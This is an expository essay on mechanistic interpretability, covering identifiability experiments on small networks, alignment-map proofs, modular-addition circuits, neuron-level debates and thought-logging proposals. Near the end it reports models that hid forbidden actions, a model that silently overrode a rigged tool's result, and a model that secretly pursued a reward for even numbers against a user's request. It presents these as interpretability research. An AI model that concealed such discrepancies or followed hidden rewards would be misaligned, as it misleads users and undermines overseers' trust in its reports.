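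Dennett extended reverse engineering to the mind. He wrote that he, Marr and the AI pioneer Allen Newell had all assumed it was the right way to do cognitive science. On this view, natural selection takes the place of the designer, and researchers could prove they understood a mental mechanism by building one that worked.

### Copying porcelain and copying a computer

Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, in *Modern Alchemy*, object that "reverse engineering" covers two incompatible tasks, neither of which suits the mind. They illustrate the difference with two historical cases.

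Europeans bought Chinese porcelain for centuries before they could make it. Potters in Florence produced an imitation in about 1575, and the alchemist Johann Böttger made true porcelain in Saxony in 1708. A Jesuit missionary described the Chinese method in letters to France in 1712 and 1722. People could judge each imitation by comparing properties such as whiteness and translucency with those of the original.

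IBM's System/360, a family of large computers that all ran the same machine code, reached the market in 1965. The Soviet Union and its allies began a joint project to copy it in 1967 and produced their first machine in 1971. Their computers ran IBM's software, but their internal parts could be quite different from IBM's. American intelligence analysts could not trace the instruction logic of one model, the ES-1040, to any Western machine. Comparing parts would therefore have been a poor way to judge how good the copy was.

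Guest and colleagues define the two tasks formally:

| | Copying a substance | Copying a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Given | Possible ingredients I, possible methods M, and a target T with certain properties | Possible electronic parts E, possible designs D, and a target computer t |
| Find | Some ingredients I′ from I and a method m from M | A computer c that uses parts from E and a design from D |
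| Test | The product m(I′) matches every relevant property of T | Every program P that runs on t also runs on c, and c(P, i) = t(P, i) for every input i |

Both searches are enormous. Fifty possible ingredients can form 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion, before anyone chooses the amounts or the kiln temperature. Guest and colleagues give a figure more than 100,000 times larger, but their argument doesn't depend on it. They add that, by Rice's theorem, no general method can decide whether two computers are equivalent. The copiers relied on hints, with spying helping both the potters and the computer engineers. The engineers also had licences and knew IBM's instructions.

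The size of a search matters less when people have some idea what to look for. The Soviet project took about four years because its engineers knew what each instruction should do and how to build circuits that would do it. Guest and colleagues reply that people who study the mind have no plans to steal and no designer whose intentions they could discover.

They also accuse many neuroscientists of confusing the two tasks. These researchers call the brain a computer, but judge their models by how closely the models' activity correlates with brain recordings, as if comparing samples of porcelain. Two identical laptops can show unrelated pictures, and two very different computers can play the same film.

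This is a good reason to distrust correlations, but internal evidence is still useful. The formal test for a computer considers only outputs, so it can't show whether a machine multiplies by repeated addition or by shifting, but inspecting the registers can. The definition also describes making a copy, which engineers can do without understanding the programs it will run. Soviet engineers, for example, could reproduce IBM's instructions without knowing how any particular payroll program worked.

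Guest and colleagues say that nobody has ever literally reverse engineered something that people didn't design. The barn owl may be a counterexample, since biologists found the circuit that Jeffress's algorithm had led them to expect. Guest and colleagues would probably call this ordinary science, in which researchers propose a theory and test it, so the disagreement is partly about what to call the work. But the biologists had no manual for the owl's nervous system and could not assume that it followed an engineer's conventions.

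### Objectives without a plan

A trained neural network falls between an engineered machine and a brain, since people choose its objective but nobody plans the mechanisms that training produces.

A copy of a network's weights would pass the test for copying a computer but explain nothing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses "reverse engineering" in a more demanding sense, to mean dividing a network into components and then identifying what each one does. It contrasts this with choosing a concept the network might use and looking for components that correspond to it. Software experts use both approaches, reading a function to find out what it does and searching for features they expect a program to have.

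A network is harder to divide up than most software. Compilers blur the boundaries between functions but usually leave many in place. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), a network's obvious parts, such as individual units and attention heads (which pass information between positions in a text), often don't correspond to meaningful jobs. The parts also don't contain error messages or standard requests that could serve as beacons.

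The training objective provides some of the guidance that a designer's purpose would. If training rewards a language model for accurate predictions, researchers can ask how a component might improve them. Dennett asks this kind of question, but it may not have an answer for every component, because training can leave behind parts that do nothing useful. Training can also produce methods that no programmer would choose. The expert who blamed his decompiler for an odd loop could rely on programmers to avoid writing such loops, but researchers have no similar reason to expect a network's methods to look sensible.

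*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is more optimistic and holds that trained networks already contain explanations that researchers can extract. Researchers still have to test whether a given network contains such an explanation, whereas we know that compiled software once had source code, even if nobody can recover all of it.

Researchers can save copies of a neural network throughout its training and watch a mechanism develop. People who analyse software often have no comparable record. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that interpretability research has concentrated on describing finished mechanisms and should also explain how and why they form. The saved copies can show when a component appeared and whether the network's predictions improved at the same time, but researchers still have to work out what the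 component contributed.

Proposed explanations of a trained network are also harder to check. Kohli and colleagues could compare recovered code with the original source and compile it to see whether the bytes matched. Researchers who propose an algorithm for a trained network can check it only against the network's outputs and the effects of changing its activations, and several algorithms may pass both checks.

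## Small neural networks with many valid explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to test possible explanations one by one. They wanted to know whether the usual criteria for an explanation leave exactly one valid candidate, a property called identifiability.

The main example is a network with two inputs, two layers of three units each, and one output. It computes exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 only when the inputs differ. Explaining the network means identifying which simpler gates it uses to get this result and which units act as those gates.

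### Two ways to search

Some researchers look for a circuit first and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues imitated this approach by listing every subset of units and connections that joins the inputs to the output. They ran each subset on its own and kept those that always gave the right answer. For each of these perfect circuits, they then looked for ways to treat every unit as a logic gate, working from the inputs towards the output. An interpretation was valid if the gates agreed with the units' activations for every input.

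Other researchers choose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. One algorithm for XOR uses an OR gate and a NAND gate, which gives 0 only if both inputs are 1. XOR is 1 when both gates give 1.

Researchers use interchange interventions to test whether a certain unit holds the NAND gate's result. If it does, copying the unit's activation from a run on 0 and 0 into a run on 1 and 1 should change the network's answer from 0 to 1, because NAND's result becomes 1 while OR still gives 1. Each run can use any of XOR's four input pairs, so there are 16 such tests for each gate. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of tests in which the network and the algorithm agree, and a mapping is perfect if it scores 100%.

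The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. In the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and counted only minimal mappings, which excludes some near-duplicates. They still found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm, so the tests did not determine which algorithm the network was running or where in the network it ran.

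### What the explanations disagree about

These totals include many small variations. For example, a perfect circuit didn't have to be as small as possible, so a working circuit with one harmless extra connection counted as a separate circuit.

Méloux and colleagues give more detailed results for a second XOR network, which had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. Of the 56 formulas for XOR they considered, four fitted this network. One gives 1 when NAND and OR are both 1, and another gives 1 when AND and NOR are both 0. Swapping 0 and 1 in the outputs of NAND and OR gives AND and NOR, and the mappings for the two formulas use the same units, so the formulas differ no more than the two engineers' descriptions of the burglar alarm. The remaining two formulas are another such pair, with a redundant step added. One of them works out XOR and then checks that OR is also 1, which is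 always true when XOR is 1.

Other disagreements are more serious. One of the 59 circuits has 24 interpretations. In half of them, one unit in the first layer is a NAND gate and its neighbour is a NOR gate, and in the other half they have changed places. This is possible because each unit has low, middle and high activations, and the interpretations draw the line between 0 and 1 in different places. Here are the two readings of one of the units:

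| Inputs | Activation | 1 if above −0.003 | 1 if above 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | High | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | Middle | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | Low | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | | NAND | NOR |

Shagrir's circuit with three voltages has the same ambiguity. A researcher who allowed three values could avoid it by saying that both units record roughly how many inputs are 1. The search allowed only two values for each variable, so the two readings counted as rival explanations.

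### Larger networks and harder tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks of different sizes, trained on XOR and other simple gates. The median number of explanations rose steeply:

| | Two units per layer | Five units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretations of circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Perfect minimal mappings | 8 | 3,700 |

These medians exclude networks in which the search found no explanation. The number of interpretations is an undercount, because there were too many circuits to test them all and the search covered only those that left out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation.

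Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate, perhaps because they had fewer spare units. The number of explanations per gate fell as networks learned up to four gates, but showed no clear change beyond that. This is mildly encouraging for people who study language models, which learn a great many tasks, although these networks had only three units per layer.

Better training made less difference. Training the networks to almost zero error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Adding random noise to the inputs during training cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Some untrained networks with random weights happened to compute a gate, and these also had several valid explanations.

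Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It takes in 784 pixels, passes them through two layers of 128 units and then three layers of three, and ends in one output. They could not search the whole network, so they searched the part from the first three-unit layer to the output and found 3,209 perfect circuits. Joining any of these to all the earlier layers gives a perfect circuit for the whole network, which therefore has at least 3,209.

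Choosing the simplest explanation did not single one out in these experiments, and it's hard to see why an explanation should be ruled out because it has one more unit than a completely different one. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers might accept several explanations if each helps them to predict or control the network. Physicists do something similar with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Researchers who want a single explanation will need stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network.

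### A proof that any algorithm fits

In these experiments, each gate had to match particular units. Researchers often allow more freedom by first re-describing a layer's activations with an alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow any alignment map, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

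- It is possible to number the inputs one by one, as it is for texts and digital images.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and units for the algorithm's variables to fit in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network always gives the right answer.

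Most of these conditions are easy to meet. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers, the type of network used for language models, almost certainly meet the second if their weights are random and their numbers have unlimited precision.

The proof builds an alignment map that works like an enormous lookup table:

1. Each input produces its own pattern of activations in a layer. The map replaces this pattern with a list of code numbers, chosen so that any one of them is enough to identify the pattern.
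2. Each of the algorithm's variables gets one of these code numbers. Since the code identifies the input, we can look up the value that the variable should have.
3. An interchange intervention replaces one code with the code from another input. The codes in the layer now point to different inputs, which never happens when the network runs normally.
4. For each mixture of codes, we work out what the algorithm would answer. The map then turns the mixture into a set of activations that makes the network give that answer. There are always enough unused sets of activations to do this.

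The network's processing plays almost no part in the last step, because the map already contains the algorithm's answer. Aaronson made the same complaint about using a waterfall to play chess, and Putnam's argument about the rock relies on a similar freedom to choose the mapping. But Putnam's mapping covered only what the rock happened to do, while this map also gives the right result for every interchange intervention.

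### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained language model

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to act as alignment maps and tested them on language models. In their task, a sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana".

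The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. If the giver is named first, the algorithm answers with the second name, and vice versa. An interchange intervention replaces this variable's value with its value from another sentence. If the giver's position differs between the two sentences, the swap should change the model's answer to the other name.

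Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They trained each map on a million interventions and tested it on new sentences. On models with random weights, which cannot do the task, the maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. The two smallest models never learned the task, but after full training the maps could still match the algorithm to them, though less accurately.

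The theorem doesn't cover these cases, since it assumes that the network solves the task. But every test includes an intervention, and the map determines which activations the model receives afterwards. A powerful map can therefore supply an ability that the model lacks, so a perfect score may reflect what the map has learned rather than what the model does.

### Linear and non-linear maps

One solution is to allow only linear maps, which are too simple to do much computing. On the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's. The most powerful non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task at about step 3,000.

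Sutter and colleagues also trained small networks to run a known algorithm, so they knew the right answer in advance. The task has three pairs of objects. The answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the other pairs does too. One algorithm, And-Or-And, checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, checks whether the middle and last pairs both match, and accepts either result. The other, And-Or, checks whether the first or last pair matches, then whether the middle pair does. They always agree on the answer but have different internal variables. These are the scores in the layer that the researchers had trained to hold the variables:

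| Network trained to run | Linear map, same algorithm | Linear map, other algorithm | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | Perfect | About 75% | Almost no difference between the algorithms |
| And-Or | Perfect | About 65% | Perfect for both |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm in both networks, but non-linear maps distinguished the algorithms only barely or not at all.

Non-linear maps also obscured where information was easiest to find. In another task, small networks compared two pairs of vectors, much as the hand-built network compares two pairs of inputs. Linear maps worked well in the early layers but much less well in the third. Non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer, so they did not show this difference.

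Restricting researchers to linear maps also has a drawback, because some networks store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks store each symbol as a list of numbers, whose direction shows which symbol it is and whose size shows its place in the sequence. A linear map can't separate the stored symbols properly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no large language model that stored one of an algorithm's variables non-linearly, but nobody has shown that it can't happen.

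Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers may miss variables that a network uses if they allow only linear maps, but allowing any map can lead them to find variables that it doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

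### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but reply that most algorithms that fit a network explain it poorly. Researchers see only a small sample of what a system does and want to know what it will do in other situations or after more training.

Suppose a child can say whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, such as both pairs matching. If she does this by comparing the two items in each pair and then comparing the results, she should also be able to do the task with arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. An explanation that only listed her answers for shapes and faces would not predict this. Geiger and colleagues think that an algorithm supports such predictions only if its variables correspond to something in how the system works, which an arbitrary map does not guarantee.

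An experiment with new names partly supports them. In the main tests, the test sentences were new, but their names could also appear in the sentences used to train the map. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained 410-million-parameter model, because the map had relied on familiar names. They could still match it to the trained model, perfectly with a non-linear map and fairly well with a linear one.

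But testing on new inputs doesn't always identify the algorithm. In the networks trained to run And-Or, non-linear maps fitted both algorithms perfectly on inputs that weren't in the maps' training data. Those inputs came from the same random source as the training examples, so testing on more unusual inputs might have distinguished the algorithms.

Geiger and colleagues also write that the interventions "could not even be learned" with reversible neural networks, the kind that Sutter and colleagues used as non-linear maps. This is too broad, since many of those maps scored close to 100%. The clear failures were narrower:

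- In the task with two pairs of vectors, no map scored much above 50%, the same as guessing, for an algorithm that keeps a copy of the first vector. The non-linear maps did almost perfectly on the other two algorithms for that task.
- No map worked for the untrained 410-million-parameter model when the test used new names.
- Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five versions of that model, each with different random starting weights. One version learned the task, but they could not find a good map for it. They suspect that they had not trained the map well enough.

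The first failure probably occurred because the maps were too small. Keeping track of a whole vector requires far more detail than recording whether two vectors match. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million examples, it scored no more than 55% even on its training examples.

### An algorithm that researchers recovered

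Researchers have still worked out how some small networks compute their outputs. The best-known example is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), in which Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock.

On an ordinary clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. Together they make 420, which is a full circle plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The network also treated numbers as angles. It stored the sine and cosine of each angle and combined them using rules from school trigonometry:

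```
cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y
```

It then gave each possible answer a score, cos(x + y − z), where z is the angle for that answer. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other. On a clock with 113 hours, the answers on either side of the right one would score about 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from 1, so the network added up the scores from several clocks whose hands turn at different speeds. Only the right answer scores high on all of them.

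Nanda and colleagues found these sines and cosines in the network's weights and activations. Removing the ones the algorithm needs ruined the network's performance, while removing the rest did little harm. The network had first memorized the sums it was shown and only much later became able to do new ones. Copies of the network saved during training showed that the trigonometric method developed gradually before this sudden improvement.

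This explanation had many more chances to fail than an explanation of an XOR network. XOR has only four possible inputs, so many different explanations can fit them all. There are 12,769 possible sums modulo 113, and a few angles account for how the network computes them. Another explanation might also fit, but it would have to explain why the weights follow these sines and cosines so closely.

### Clocks and pizzas

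Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some neural networks learn a different method for modular addition. They named the original method "Clock" and the new one "Pizza".

A network using the Pizza method finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the clock face. For 9 and 5, this point is in the direction of 7 from the centre, and for 1 and 1 it is 1 itself. Since 7 and 1 are opposite each other, both points lie on the same line through the centre. Every pair of numbers that adds up to two o'clock has its halfway point on this line, so the network can get the answer by finding which line the point is on.

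This is harder when the two numbers are almost opposite each other, because the halfway point is close to the centre, where all the lines meet. A Pizza network's output is therefore less confident for such pairs, while a Clock network's confidence is about the same for all pairs. Zhong and colleagues could use this difference to tell which method a network had learned. Small changes in a network's design or starting weights could change which method it learned, and some networks used several methods side by side.

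The researchers found different algorithms in different networks and had evidence that distinguished them. An explanation of one network may therefore be wrong for another trained on the same data for the same task. This is different from finding several explanations for one network.

### Rival accounts of shuffling

Modular addition belongs to a family of problems in which two operations combine to make a third. For example, there are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing any two in a row has the same result as doing one of the 120. Mathematicians call such a set of operations a group. Researchers have trained small networks to take two rearrangements and name the one that has the same result as doing both.

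In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda concluded that these networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix, a table of numbers. The network multiplies the matrices for the two rearrangements and selects the answer whose matrix best fits the product. This extends the Clock method, because a matrix can also describe the turning of a clock hand.

Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied similar networks in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded instead that the networks sort rearrangements into classes called cosets. For example, sorting the 120 rearrangements by where they put the top card gives five classes of 24. A network can narrow the possibilities down to one answer by combining information about many such classes. Both teams supported their accounts with experiments on the networks' internals.

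In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues argued in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* that both accounts were incomplete. They described structure that the earlier teams had missed and tried to use their explanation to prove how accurate a network is. An explanation that omits something important will usually guarantee only a low accuracy. For 45% of the networks they trained on rearrangements of five objects, their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy. They could get no useful guarantee from the earlier accounts alone. This test is stricter than checking an explanation against some experiments, but a different explanation could still give an equally good guarantee.

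### Comparing networks without explaining them

Researchers may want to know whether two networks work in the same way before they know how either one works. For instance, if a small network and a large one share an algorithm, researchers could study the small one instead. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to check whether two networks share an algorithm without stating what it is.

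The method makes altered copies of each network, changing only parts that don't contribute to the task, so each copy should still use the same algorithm as the original. It then measures how well a linear map can convert one network's activations into another's. If two networks share an algorithm, each should resemble the other about as closely as it resembles its own altered copies. The score, called congruity, is close to 1 when these similarities are about equal and close to 0 when each network is always closer to its own copies.

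Sun and Toneva first tried the method on transformers whose algorithms they knew. The task was to check whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average was 0.43 for pairs that used different sorting algorithms, and 0.01 when one network sorted and the other counted. The method could therefore detect broad similarities between algorithms as well as exact matches.

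Sun and Toneva then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier studies had found that models within each family solve this task in the same way, but that the two families solve it differently. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families had higher scores than expected, which Sun and Toneva could not fully explain.

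This method doesn't require researchers to choose a description of the algorithm, but it depends on other choices that cause problems in small networks. To make the altered copies, researchers have to know which parts of a network don't matter for the task. The first XOR network had 85 perfect circuits, and a unit that one circuit leaves out may be essential to another. The method also compares activations with linear maps, so it may miss a similarity between two networks if one stores the same information non-linearly.

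## Reading algorithms and beliefs out of language models

### The hope of decompiling a network

Language models have billions of parameters, far too many for the exhaustive searches that researchers can run on an XOR network. Early researchers hoped to do for these models what a decompiler does for programs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes Elhage and colleagues, who compared the work to turning "complicated binaries into human-readable source code". They thought such a translation might explain a model's known faults, uncover new ones, and even anticipate faults in models not yet built.

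A disassembler starts by splitting a file into instructions. The matching step for a network is to split it into parts that each do a job. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey by more than two dozen researchers from companies and universities, treats this step as far from solved. The obvious parts are the network's units, or neurons, but early studies found many that seemed to have several unrelated jobs. A well-known neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

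The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated things in the same ones. Suppose a network has two neurons and must record three features, A, B and C, each of which is rare. It can give each feature its own pair of activations:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for B, a later layer multiplies the two activations by −0.5 and 0.87 and adds the products. The total is about 1 if only B is present and about −0.5 if only A or only C is, and the layer can turn negative totals into 0. This works as long as the features rarely occur together. If A and B are both present, the check for each gives only about 0.5. Somebody who studied neuron 1 alone would see it react to all three features and couldn't say what it was for.

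If networks store information like this, researchers have to undo the mixing before they can read it. They usually train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to approximate each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a very long list, hoping that each direction stands for one concept. The approximation loses information. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million directions on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's approximations, GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

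Two of the largest teams in the field have since lowered their aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress on them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. That team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what was happening inside them at the time.

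### Can people read single neurons?

Between these two announcements, Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata reports retraining the image network that had supplied much of the evidence for superposition. The original had almost no readable neurons in its last layer. After adding ordinary improvements from later designs, without changing the network's size or training data, Cammarata found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata explains that the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape found in both.

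Cammarata then audited Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Roughly 90% of these sides had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable by its loosest criterion.

These percentages depend on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and someone looking for a connection can find one between almost any two things. Cammarata accepts that the thresholds matter and doesn't put much weight on the exact figures. Watching a neuron develop during training is a better way to check whether its jobs are related. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.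 Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its jobs unrelated, but copies saved during training show how one grew out of another.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more systematic tests on another Qwen model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each token (a word or piece of a word), the model's loss, which measures how bad its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does, and another model used these descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. This test was easier than it sounds, because the passages that didn't make the neuron fire were random text, and it's easier to tell a passage about Colorado from random text than from a passage about Utah. In a harder test, new text written from the descriptions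 made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Earlier researchers had mostly asked what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron contributes when it fires. A neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to a running total that the layers pass along. Shone and Dunlap read this list with the Jacobian lens. This tool takes a table of how the later numbers would change if the earlier ones changed slightly, and averages it over many positions in many texts (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Some positions are so noisy that they spoil the average, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version that mostly discards them.

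One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on an unrelated question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). An automated description of what activates this neuron didn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

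A reply on the forum LessWrong questioned how far the sparsity result extends. Tigges and colleagues had measured it in a single model, which divides its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some of them for each token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the number they needed still rose:

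| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The model that Tigges and colleagues had tested also looked less sparse once inneratom-ai counted an expert that is always on, needing 12% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%.

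Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect one-line description, a person reading one per second would need more than three days to read the descriptions of the neurons behind a single token, and would then have to work out how those neurons combined. A reader of decompiled code has the same problem with a hundred-thousand-line program, even if every variable is well named. *Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical responses. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because naming a machine's parts is only a small portion of explaining what it does.

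The names can still be useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword searches, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did. Shone and Dunlap also tested "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and most appeared to hide it instead.

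A readable description of a language model can be false. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because they had run so many comparisons that some succeeded by chance. Méloux and colleagues report that several popular interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can likewise produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. They recommend treating each explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives.

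### A log of a system's thoughts

Even a complete account of a model's algorithm might leave us unsure what the model believes or wants, if it believes or wants anything. David Chalmers took up this problem in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he proposed "thought logging", in which a second system would keep a running list of an AI system's important propositional attitudes. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a claim that can be true or false, such as believing it, doubting it or wanting it to be true.

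An incident at Anthropic shows what we might learn from such a log. A user asked the model Claude Opus 4.6 to use a tool to calculate a sum whose answer is 491, but researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the tool's result. We would call the answer dishonest if a log had shown that the model believed the tool had returned 492 and had a goal of hiding this. If the log had shown only the belief that the answer was 491, we would say that the model had been careless, or perhaps that it had simply done the sum correctly itself.

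Chalmers reviewed the methods researchers might use and found something missing from each. A probe can test only for beliefs that researchers already have in mind. A sparse autoencoder can find unexpected concepts, such as Russia, but it doesn't show whether the model believes, doubts or wants anything about Russia. A model's written reasoning contains whole sentences, but these may not match the process that produced its answer.

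The log also has to be limited, because a system might have endless beliefs that it has never used, as Dennett's example of the zebras without overcoats shows. Chalmers therefore concentrated on the attitudes that matter to the system's current activity. The hardest part is explaining what makes an internal state a belief in one proposition rather than another. On some theories the answer depends on the system's surroundings and history, which researchers may not be able to infer from its activations. Chalmers allowed the log to include states that play a similar role to beliefs, since he did not assume that AI systems have beliefs exactly like ours.

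### Translating activations into sentences

The closest thing to a thought log so far may be the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic. It works like this:

1. A language model reads some text, and the researchers record its activations at one position, about two-thirds of the way through its layers.
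2. A copy of the model, called the verbalizer, receives these numbers and writes a description in English.
3. Another copy, called the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to work out the original numbers.
4. Training adjusts both copies to make the reconstruction more accurate.

The researchers score a reconstruction by comparing its error with that of a simple guess:

```
score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction)
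            / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)
```

A score of 0 means doing no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. Before the main training, the researchers taught the verbalizer to write summaries of the text, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. The finished versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In the rigged-tool case, the descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. References to deception appeared only where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. A separate technique that traces causes through the network also indicated that the earlier answer had outweighed the tool's.

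The training doesn't require descriptions to be true. When the model read a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. We can catch this kind of error by reading the text, but we can't check a description of what the model thinks this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur at several positions. Such claims were true more often when they could check.

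The researchers also edited descriptions to see how the model's output changed. In one experiment, the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single position. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change. Editing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

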